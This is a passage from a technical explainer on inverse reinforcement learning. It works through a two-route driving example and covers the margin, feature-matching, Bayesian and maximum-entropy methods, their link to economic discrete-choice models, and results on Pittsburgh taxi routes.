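# Inverse reinforcement learning compared with other ways of specifying a reward

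## Rewards, policies and human intentions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone was trying to achieve from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state, action or whole course of behaviour, with higher numbers meaning better. IRL is called "inverse" because it starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function.

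In machine learning, the problem dates from Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which gave three algorithms for it. Economists were already estimating people's preferences from their choices. Daniel McFadden did it for one-off choices in 1973, and John Rust for sequences of choices in 1987. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Rawat and John Rust, shows that the two fields began independently and ended up with very similar mathematics. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a paper on route recommendation, traces the problem to Rudolf Kálmán's 1964 work on "inverse optimal control".

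### A fork in the road

Suppose drivers can take two routes across town. Route A takes 10 minutes and has one steep hill. Route B takes 14 minutes and is flat. Drivers take Route B on 73% of recorded trips.

A *state* is the situation the decision-maker is in, which in this example is the driver's position at the fork. A fuller model would also include the traffic and the time of day. An *action* is one of the options available in that state, here turning towards A or turning towards B. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. At this fork they are trivial, since a driver who turns towards B always ends up on B. If route A sometimes iced over, they would include the chance of getting stuck. A *trajectory* is one sequence of states and actions, such as a single recorded trip. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt together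 with the model's response.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Two examples are "always take A" and "take B with probability 0.73". The second describes these drivers as a group.

Next comes the reward. A *feature* is a measured property of a state or trajectory, and the route example has two of them, minutes and hills. The reward function gives each a weight:

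$$\text{reward} = -(w_{\text{time}} \times \text{minutes}) - (w_{\text{hill}} \times \text{hills})$$

So a trip by A earns $-10\,w_{\text{time}} - w_{\text{hill}}$ and a trip by B earns $-14\,w_{\text{time}}$. Both terms are negative because minutes and hills make a trip worse. Someone with the trip records knows the minutes, the hills and the 73%, but not the two weights. Real route choice has the same structure but more features. The travellers in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety, scenery and road conditions, and the only evidence of how they weigh these is the routes they took.

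Most tasks involve many decisions in a row, so there has to be a way of adding rewards up. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full amount, and with $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the task never ends. The *value* of an action is the expected return after taking it. The optimal value, written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Value and reward can differ sharply, since a state with a poor immediate reward may lead to large rewards later. For that reason, many reinforcement learning algorithms work mainly by estimating values.

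*Regret* is the true reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Suppose the true weights were 1 per minute and 10 per hill. Then the reward is −20 for A and −14 for B, so "always take A" has a regret of 6 per trip. The drivers' own policy has a regret of 1.62 per trip, because they take A on 27% of trips and lose 6 each time.

Together, the states, actions, transition dynamics, reward function and discount factor form a Markov decision process. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return in such a process, usually by trial and error. The algorithm tries actions, records the rewards and shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. In chess, for example, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Programs that started from little more than this reward became stronger than any human player by playing against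 themselves.

### Why the reward is the hard part

The rules of chess define its reward, but very few other tasks come with a reward already defined. Rawat and Rust repeat an example from Paul Christiano and colleagues, who pointed out in 2017 that reinforcement learning does not specify what reward would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg.

Suppose a programmer is writing a reward for a robot that clears a table. A first attempt might give one point for every object the robot removes, but the quickest way to earn those points is to sweep everything onto the floor. If the programmer adds a penalty for breakages, the robot carries the plates carefully to the sink, along with a vase of flowers and a half-finished jigsaw. Further terms can protect the vase and the jigsaw. The programmer then has to decide how many points the robot should gain for scrubbing off a faint ring left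 by a wet glass, and how many it should lose for wearing away the varnish. The table's owner has an opinion about this, in the sense that they would stop scrubbing at some point, but they have almost certainly never attached a number to it.

The difficulty in writing a reward by hand is mostly in choosing the weights. Listing the things that matter is tedious but possible, but people get stuck when they have to say how much of one is worth giving up for another. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where it may be hard to write down exactly how the desiderata trade off. Yet drivers make these trade-offs every day without difficulty. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), adds that an optimiser can exploit a badly chosen reward in ways nobody wanted, and that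 learning by trial and error can be costly or dangerous when the learner is a physical machine with people around it. Showing the robot what to do is sometimes easier than specifying a reward.

The basic case for IRL is that when people can do a task but cannot write a reward function for it, we may be able to infer one from how they do it.

### What people do, what they want, and the number that stands for it

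Discussions of reward learning often run three different things together.

In the route example, the 73% describes what people do, but the figure is ambiguous. It might mean that each driver takes B about three times in four, or that roughly three quarters of drivers always take B and the rest never do.

A person's choice may not show what they want. A driver who takes route B may dislike steep hills, but they may also be towing a caravan, have learned the route before A opened, or believe that A is slower. The choice reflects the driver's view of hills in only some of these cases.

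The reward function is a mathematical object that an analyst uses to represent people's wants, and it can represent them poorly. The formula above has no term for a bakery on route B, so if drivers take that route for the bread, any method that uses this formula will attribute their choice to the lack of a hill. Some wants may not fit any reward function, however many features it has. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite their own earlier work, which gives examples of natural preferences that no reward function can express.

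The gap between what people do and what they want is the harder one for IRL, because IRL observes only what they do. Skalse and Abate give an example with two train routes. One is direct, and the other involves several changes but is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection. An ideal planner might take the second route, while an ordinary person who knows that they sometimes miss trains may well take the first. An observer who assumes that travellers are ideal planners would see this person board the direct train and conclude that they care little about time or dislike changing trains, though neither need be true.

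Every IRL method needs a *behavioural model*, an assumed link between a person's reward function and their actions. Skalse and Abate say that a complete account of this link would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. In practice, IRL methods use much simpler models.

### The Boltzmann-rational rule

The simplest model assumes that people always take the best option, but it doesn't fit the route example. If all the drivers shared one reward function and always maximised it, they would all take the same route, unless the two routes tied exactly. Without a tie, the model gives probability zero to something 27% of drivers do, so it is a poor basis for inferring their reward function.

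The usual repair is to suppose that people choose better options more often, without always choosing the best. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a rationality parameter, $\beta$:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options and makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, the person chooses the best option more often. With two options whose values differ by 2 points, the better one gets 50% of the choices at $\beta = 0$, about 88% at $\beta = 1$ and about 99.8% at $\beta = 3$. Even a very bad option has some chance of being chosen, so no single odd choice can refute the model.

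This formula depends only on differences in value, so adding 100 points to every option doesn't change the choice probabilities. It also makes larger mistakes less likely. A Boltzmann-rational driver will often pick a route that is one minute too long, but hardly ever one that is an hour too long. That seems roughly right for people, at least when they know what the options are.

Economists use a close relative of this rule, the multinomial logit model, but they assume that nobody makes mistakes. Each driver adds a private, momentary consideration to the value of each route (a headache, a wish to see the river) and picks the route with the higher total. The analyst can't see these private terms. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, the proportions of drivers the analyst sees taking each route follow the same exponential formula. Rawat and Rust give the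 derivation. For a single choice like the fork, the two rules agree exactly. Over a sequence of choices they differ slightly, because the economists' values allow for the private considerations that will arise later, whereas $Q^*$ assumes perfect choices from the next step on.

The two explanations fit the trip records equally well, but they differ on why 27% of drivers took the hill. Under the first, B is the better route and those drivers made a mistake, while under the second they had reasons for their choice. The difference matters when building a machine to give people what they want, but the formula can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

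### Two aims

People infer rewards either to make a machine act well or to find out what a person or animal values. Both purposes go back to the start of the field. Ng and Russell offered IRL as a way to acquire skilled behaviour and to determine what reward a natural system is optimising. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) made the same distinction between learning a policy from an expert and wanting to know the reward for its own sake.

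A method can produce a policy that performs well without recovering the expert's reward function. Abbeel and Ng said that their own algorithm may never recover that function, but that its policy will still perform close to the expert as measured by it. In the route example, the drivers average 12.92 minutes and 0.27 hills per trip. A routing program with the same averages earns the same average reward whatever the two weights are, because the weights multiply the same totals. The program therefore matches the drivers' performance without anyone learning how much they mind hills. It does no better than the drivers, because it also matches any mistakes they make. The argument requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the measured features, so matching minutes and hills is not enough if the bakery also matters.

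According to Skalse and Abate, what a method must achieve depends on its purpose. It is crucial that the inferred preferences are the person's real ones when the goal is to understand the person, but this is not fundamentally important when the goal is imitation, as long as the preferences help. Understanding the person is difficult because several reward functions can fit even perfect data equally well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Russell had already noticed this problem in 1998.

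The difference matters when the world changes. If the city dug a tunnel that spared route A its hill, or opened a third road with two hills and an 8-minute journey, the matching program would have no basis for choosing, but someone who knew the weights could work out the answer. Economists usually want to know preferences so that they can answer this kind of question. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had varied so little, past behaviour offered almost no direct evidence of what Danes would do under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and simulated the alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.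 A model that only reproduced how Danes already bought cars could not have supported the claim about who would be better off.

### The rivals

IRL is one of several ways to get a machine to do what people want, and each of the others would treat the fork differently.

The oldest alternative to inverse reinforcement learning is to write the reward by hand. A programmer picks the time weight and the hill weight or, in tasks where success is easy to check, writes an automatic test that gives out the reward. Another is to show people pairs of trajectories, ask which is better, and train a neural network (a reward model) to give the preferred one a higher number. A third combines several kinds of human input, such as trip records, comparisons and corrections, and treats them all as evidence about the same reward function. The last, behaviour cloning, uses no reward and trains a policy by supervised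 learning to predict what the expert would do in each state.

Gammelli and colleagues contrast cloning with IRL in a very similar setting, where a robot must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, and can fail at junctions the expert never visited. IRL might instead learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful at any junction. At the fork itself, though, a cloned policy would do fine, because it would send 73% of cars down route B.

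## How inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward from behaviour

An IRL problem starts from a Markov decision process without its reward function, which Abbeel and Ng write as $\text{MDP}\setminus R$. The analyst knows the states, actions, transition dynamics and discount factor, and has a set of demonstrations, which are trajectories that a person or expert produced. The task is to use these demonstrations as evidence of what that person wants and find a reward function that would explain them.

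Searching over every conceivable reward function is hopeless, so most methods fix the features in advance and look only for the weights:

$$R(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s) = \theta_1\phi_1(s) + \theta_2\phi_2(s) + \dots$$

Here $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a state and $\theta$ lists their weights. At the fork in the road, the features are minutes and hills, and $\theta = (-w_{\text{time}}, -w_{\text{hill}})$.

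Anyone who only wants the behaviour could copy it directly. Ng and Russell, quoted by Rawat and Rust, give a reason to recover a reward instead, which is that the reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy does. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 segments, with over 900,000 possible moves from one segment to the next. A policy for that network needs an instruction for every segment, and a new set of instructions for every destination, whereas the paper's reward function used 22 features with the same weights for every destination. Abbeel and Ng go further, saying that all of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

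That is a premise of the field rather than a finding. The 22 weights also describe a driver's behaviour only when combined with a map and a planning algorithm that turns weights into routes, and someone had to choose the features. Where all of these are available, as they are for roads, estimating 22 weights takes fewer demonstrations than estimating a separate turn for every junction and destination.

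### Too many rewards fit

Suppose every driver took Route B, the flat 14-minute road, on every trip. Route B is the best choice whenever $w_{\text{hill}} \ge 4\,w_{\text{time}}$. Weights of 1 per minute and 4 per hill satisfy this condition, as do weights of 1 and 1,000, and weights of 0 and 0.

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the general form of the test. Let $R$ be a list with one reward per state, $P_\pi$ the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and $P_a$ the same table for someone who always takes action $a$. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

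$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state under the expert's policy. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the expert's action leads on average to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. Since $R$ is only multiplied by fixed numbers, these constraints are linear, and standard linear programming software can handle them. However, $R = 0$ always satisfies them, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

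So an IRL method needs some further principle for choosing among the rewards that fit.

### The largest margin

Ng and Russell proposed taking the reward that makes the expert look best by comparison. Their method adds up, over all states, the gap between the value of the expert's action and the value of the next best one, and maximises

$$\sum_s \Big[ Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) - \max_{a \ne \pi(s)} Q^{\pi}(s,a) \Big] - \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1 \qquad \text{with } |R(s)| \le R_{\max}$$

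where $Q^\pi$ is the value of an action to someone who follows the expert's policy afterwards. The cap $R_{\max}$ has to be there because doubling every reward would double the margin. The $\lambda$ term favours rewards that are zero in most states.

Choosing the reward with the largest margin rules out the all-zero reward, but it can select an odd one. If drivers always take B, the margin at the fork is $w_{\text{hill}} - 4\,w_{\text{time}}$. When both weights must lie between 0 and 10, the margin is largest with a hill weight of 10 and a time weight of 0, which implies that drivers don't care about time. If the time weight can go down to −10, the largest margin implies that they enjoy a longer drive. The trips support neither conclusion, since both come from the analyst's preference for a reward that makes B clearly better.

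Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich refined the idea in 2006. They required a larger margin over trajectories that differ more from the expert's:

$$\theta \cdot f(\tau_E) \;\ge\; \theta \cdot f(\tau) + L(\tau, \tau_E) - \xi$$

Here $f(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along trajectory $\tau$, and $\tau_E$ is the expert's trajectory. The loss $L$ measures how much a route differs from the expert's, for example by counting the road segments that the two don't share. The expert's route must earn slightly more reward than a route that leaves it for one block, and much more than a route across the other side of town. The slack $\xi$ lets the method violate a constraint in exchange for a penalty.

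Both versions assume that the demonstrated choice is clearly the best one, but in real demonstrations it often isn't. The drivers at the fork took B on 73% of trips. Weights can make both A and B optimal only by giving them equal reward, which leaves a margin of zero. With slack, the method of Ratliff and colleagues still gives an answer, but as long as its penalty on large weights is light, only the majority's choice affects that answer, so a split of 73 to 27 gives the same result as one of 95 to 5. Ziebart and colleagues say that this problem is common, arising whenever the demonstrator is imperfect or the model leaves out something the demonstrator cared about. They add that the method can predict a route but not its probability.

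### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng set aside the search for the right reward and looked for a policy that would do well whatever the weights were. They defined the *feature expectations* of a policy as the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

The expected return of the policy is then $\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, and the true weight vector has length at most 1, then

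$$|\theta\cdot\mu(\pi) - \theta\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \lVert\theta\rVert\,\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

This is the general form of the argument about average minutes and hills at the fork. The algorithm that finds such a policy works in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, for which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin.
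3. Stop if that margin is no larger than $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

At the end, the program mixes the policies on its list by making a weighted random choice of which one to follow at the start of each trajectory. At the fork, the mixture takes A on 27% of trips and B on the rest.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always stops, and they calculated how many demonstrations are enough. With $k$ features and a tolerated failure probability of $\delta$, it suffices to have

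$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

For two features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 175,000 trajectories. It covers the worst case, so it is mostly useful for showing how the requirement grows. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of trajectories. They also showed that when the reward isn't quite a weighted sum of the features, the resulting shortfall is at most proportional to the weighted sum's largest error in any state. Leaving a bakery out of the features therefore does little harm if drivers only slightly like bread.

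The weakness is that many policies can share the same feature counts. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion study of the same Pittsburgh drivers, describes a hypothetical driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by driving in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges on a single trip, then avoiding interstates and bridges on all the others. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee would still hold, provided that interstate miles and bridges were all the driver cared about, but the model would be a poor description of how the driver behaves.

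### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) kept all the candidate rewards and gave each a probability. Their method, Bayesian IRL, starts with a prior $P(R)$, which says how plausible each reward function was before any data came in. It then assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational and updates on each recorded choice:

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,Q^*_R(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\beta\,Q^*_R(s,a')\right)}$$

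This formula can account for a 73/27 split because it gives the worse route some probability. The output also shows how much uncertainty remains. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the prior is flat, and 73 of 100 recorded trips went by B. Then $w_{\text{hill}} - 4\,w_{\text{time}}$ lies between about 0.55 and 1.44 with 95% probability. With 10,000 trips in the same proportion, the range shrinks to between 0.95 and 1.04. But trips through this fork only provide information about this combination of the weights, so any number of trips would still leave the prior to determine which pairs of weights with the same combined value are more likely.

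Other methods also have priors, but these are implicit. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's largest-margin reward is the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which treats most rewards as likely to be close to zero.

One drawback is that the method takes a lot of computation. There are too many reward functions to list, so the program samples them with a random walk that spends more time on the more probable ones, and at every step it has to find the optimal values for a new reward function.

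Applying the softmax rule (the exponential formula above) separately at each junction causes a subtler problem. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two points. One leaves at the first junction, while the other two share a road and split later. Under the formula, half the drivers take the separate route and a quarter take each of the others, only because of where the junctions fall. The proportions change on the way back. Researchers who label sequences of text had already named this effect *label bias*. Because of it, the best route may not be the most probable one in the model.

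### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues went back to matching feature counts and, among the many distributions that match, chose the one with the most entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, so this distribution favours no trajectory more than the feature counts require. A distribution in which the driver goes in circles for 136 miles on one trip and otherwise never uses the interstate has very low entropy, so it would not be chosen.

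The derivation is short when actions have certain outcomes. Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability of trajectory $\tau$. The problem is to maximise $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, subject to two conditions: the average features must equal the expert's, $\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = \mu_E$, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Attach a Lagrange multiplier to each condition, $\theta$ to the features and $c$ to the total, and set the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero:

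$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\tau) + c = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\tau) = \frac{\exp\left(\theta\cdot f(\tau)\right)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the numerators over all trajectories. The multipliers $\theta$ have turned up exactly where reward weights would go. A trajectory with a higher total reward is exponentially more likely, and trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely. This removes the label bias, since each of the three routes now gets a third of the drivers. Whether a third each is right depends on the routes. If two of them differ only in which side of a square they pass, most people would count them as one, and the model would send too many drivers that way.

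To find the weights, make the recorded trips as probable as possible. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is $\theta\cdot\mu_E - \log Z(\theta)$. The derivative of $\log Z(\theta)$ is the model's own average feature counts, $\mu_\theta$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta = \mu_E - \mu_\theta$$

which is the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If the model drives more interstate miles than the drivers did, the interstate weight goes down. When the counts match, the gradient is zero and the search stops. The function has no false peaks, so climbing it can't get stuck, although its top may be a flat ridge instead of a point.

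For actions with uncertain outcomes, the 2008 paper multiplied the formula by the transition probabilities, assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour. Rawat and Rust note that this makes the modelled person seek risk. Suppose one road always takes 10 minutes, another takes 8 or 12 with equal chance, and each minute reduces the reward by 1 point. Both roads lose 10 points on average, but the 2008 formula in effect treats drivers as if they could choose between the 8-minute and 12-minute outcomes. It predicts that 79% of drivers will take the uncertain road, because $\tfrac12(e^{-8}+e^{-12})$ is 3.76 times $e^{-10}$.

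Ziebart and other colleagues fixed this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the person's own choices. This quantity is the *causal entropy*, $E[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)]$. Maximising it under the same feature constraints amounts to giving the person the reward $r = \theta\cdot\phi$ plus a bonus of $-\log\pi(a \mid s)$ for each choice. In any one state, then, the best policy maximises

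$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) + \text{constant}$, and therefore

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}$$

Substituting this policy back in gives the value of the state, which feeds into the value of the actions one step earlier:

$$V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

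As in Bayesian IRL, the policy is a softmax over values. Bayesian IRL uses the perfect planner's $Q^*$, but here $Q$ is calculated for a person who expects to keep choosing in the same variable way. $V$ includes every option ahead, so a road that splits later counts as two routes, and label bias doesn't return. For the two 10-minute roads, this version predicts that half the drivers take each.

The program repeats three operations:

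1. **Backward pass.** With the current weights, work back from the destination or the final time step, computing $V$ and $Q$ for every state. These give the policy.
2. **Forward pass.** Place the travellers at their starting points and push them forward through the policy and the transition dynamics, recording how often they visit each state. Multiply the visits by the features to get $\mu_\theta$.
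3. **Update.** Change the weights by a small step in the direction of the gradient: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(\mu_E - \mu_\theta)$.

The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the trip, and the two passes avoid listing them all. They still visit every state in every round, and they need the transition dynamics in advance. Later methods relax these requirements. Some of these methods are adversarial and train a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the model's.

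### Solving the fork

The route example now has an answer, or half of one. Setting $\beta$ to 1 loses nothing, because doubling $\beta$ and halving both weights leaves every probability unchanged. The model's probability of Route B is

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(w_{\text{hill}} - 4\,w_{\text{time}})\right)}$$

For this to equal 0.73, the difference $w_{\text{hill}} - 4\,w_{\text{time}}$ must be $\log(0.73/0.27)$, which is 0.995, or near enough 1. So

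$$w_{\text{hill}} = 1 + 4\,w_{\text{time}}$$

This is a line, and every point on it reproduces the 73% equally well:

| Time weight | Hill weight | Minutes a driver would spend to avoid one hill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 41 | 4.1 |

The trips do show that, if drivers dislike losing time at all, they dislike a hill more than losing 4 minutes. They don't show how much more. The entropy principle can't settle this either, because it only determines the probability the model should give to each route, and all these weights give the same probabilities. This ambiguity is the flat ridge, and later work has proved how far such ambiguity extends in general.

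Observing a different choice does help. Suppose the same drivers also choose between two flat roads of 10 and 14 minutes, and take the shorter one on 73% of trips. The roads differ only in time, so $4\,w_{\text{time}} = 1$ and the time weight is 0.25. The hill weight is then 2, so the drivers dislike one hill as much as 8 extra minutes.

The algorithm gets to the same place without any algebra. It starts with both weights at zero, so the model tosses a fair coin at each fork. At the hilly fork the drivers average 12.92 minutes and 0.27 hills, against the model's 12 minutes and 0.5 hills. At the flat fork they average 11.08 minutes, against 12. Over the two forks together:

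| | Drivers | Model | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 24.00 | 24.00 | 0 |
| Hills | 0.27 | 0.50 | −0.23 |

The first step therefore increases the penalty for hills slightly and leaves the weight on minutes unchanged. The minutes cancel out across the two forks, because drivers spent 0.92 minutes more than the coin-toss at one and 0.92 less at the other. After this step, the model avoids the hill slightly more often and takes the 14-minute road instead. It now spends more time than the drivers do, so the second step penalises minutes too. With a step size of 0.1, the weights take several hundred rounds to settle near 0.25 and 2.

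The 8-minute estimate depends on the drivers having the same weights and being equally consistent at both forks. If $\beta$ were twice as high at the flat fork, perhaps because comparing two times is easier than weighing time against hills, the same percentages would imply that drivers find a hill as bad as 12 extra minutes of driving.

### The same equations in economics

Economists derived these formulas without using entropy. In their *dynamic discrete choice* models, which apply the logit model at every step, a person picks the option with the largest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a taste shock representing the person's private considerations. If the shocks are independent Gumbel draws with mean 0 and scale 1, the person's expected value before seeing them is $\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$, which is the $V(s)$ of the maximum causal entropy method. The action probabilities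 are also given by the same softmax, and the same equation links $Q$ to the next state's $V$. Rawat and Rust conclude that the two models are mathematically equivalent under these assumptions.

On this reading, the entropy bonus is also the average taste shock for the options people choose. Among people who choose option $a$ in state $s$, the average shock is $-\log\pi(a \mid s)$, so an option that few people take must have had a strong private attraction for those who took it. At the fork, the average is 1.31 points for drivers who took the hill and 0.31 for those who took the flat road. This 1-point gap equals A's shortfall in measured value, so both groups end up equally well off on average.

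The fitting procedures match as well. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm of 1988 has an outer loop that adjusts the weights to make the data more probable and an inner loop that solves for the values. The backward pass performs the same step as the inner loop. Researchers outside economics have since used the economists' approach. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) starts from drivers' unobserved tastes, derives a decision process from them, and proves that maximum-entropy IRL is a special case. It then fits the model to recorded trips in a large Brazilian city.

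Economists use the weights to test theories and to make forecasts like the Danish one, while machine learning researchers usually use the reward to train an agent to act well. Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why a person would care about the entropy of their own policy. That is a serious objection for an economist, who wants a true account of the person, but an engineer who wants a good route planner can treat the entropy term as a convenient way of handling noise.

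### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The first large test of maximum-entropy IRL used taxis. Ziebart and colleagues collected satellite-positioning records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They cut the records into about 13,000 trips and threw out roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. A fifth of the remaining trips went into fitting the weights, and the other 7,403 were for testing. The 22 features counted miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, along with turns of each kind. Given the start and end of a test trip, each method had to predict the route:

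| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin (Ratliff and colleagues) | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax at each junction, as in Bayesian IRL | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Cheapest route under that model's weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

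The 78.79% is a share of distance, although Rawat and Rust describe the result as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths. The model predicted at least 90% of the route correctly on just over half of the trips.

Maximum entropy did best on every measure. It beat the fastest route by 6.4 percentage points of distance, while the junction-by-junction model's weights beat the fastest route by 5.4. For choosing a single route, then, learning weights at all mattered more than which probabilistic model learned them. The two models differed more in the probabilities they assigned. Maximum entropy's average log-probability was 1.06 higher, making a typical recorded trip nearly three times as probable, which is evidence that label bias does harm on real roads.

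*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used the same drivers, trained on 80% of the trips, and added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate adjustment for each road segment. The distance matched rose to 82.6%, and 61.0% of trips matched at least 90% of the way. The study also bears on Ng and Russell's claim about compactness, because Ziebart and colleagues compared their model with tables that recorded which way drivers had gone at each junction. The best table predicted the next turn correctly 86.2% of the time, and the reward model 93.2%. Adding more detail about the destination made the tables less accurate. Sorting trips by rough destination gave about 85%, but using four million possible destination squares gave 59.3%, because hardly any past trips matched. The reward model used the exact destination without this loss of accuracy. However, the tables were a weak form of copying, since they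 couldn't generalise from one junction to a similar one.

All of these models gave 25 people a single set of weights. If three quarters of drivers always avoid the hill and the rest never do, a hill weight fitted to the whole group may describe none of them. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, use the 2008 equations to sort demonstrations into groups, fit separate weights to each group, and infer which places are off limits to everyone. They tested the method on a 6-by-6 grid with 20 unlabelled trajectories, half from a simulated expert that preferred grass and half from one that preferred rocks. The method separated the two sets of preferences and found the water squares that neither expert could enter. It also marked several ordinary squares as forbidden because no trajectory had crossed them.

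## Inverse reinforcement learning in large problems

The algorithm that solved the fork repeats its backward pass after every change to the weights. With two roads, this takes very little time. In general, Rawat and Rust estimate that one sweep through the states takes about $|A||S|^2$ operations, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ is the number of actions. A backward pass can take many sweeps.

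The number of states grows very quickly with the number of variables needed to describe them. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so allowing ten values for each gives $10^{14}$ states. One sweep would then take more than $10^{28}$ operations. The sweep also needs the transition dynamics. A map supplies them for roads, but nobody knows the probabilities with which almonds slide out of a tilted cup.

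Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, note that many early methods trained a policy to convergence after every change to the reward. The weights at the fork took several hundred updates to settle. With these methods, the same number of updates on a robot would require several hundred complete runs of reinforcement learning.

### Guided cost learning

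Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, kept the maximum-entropy model, in which a trajectory has probability $\exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z$, but estimated $Z$ from samples instead of computing it exactly. (They write costs, which are negative rewards.) If a program draws $M$ trajectories from some distribution $q$, then

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp\left(R_\theta(\tau_j)\right)}{q(\tau_j)}$$

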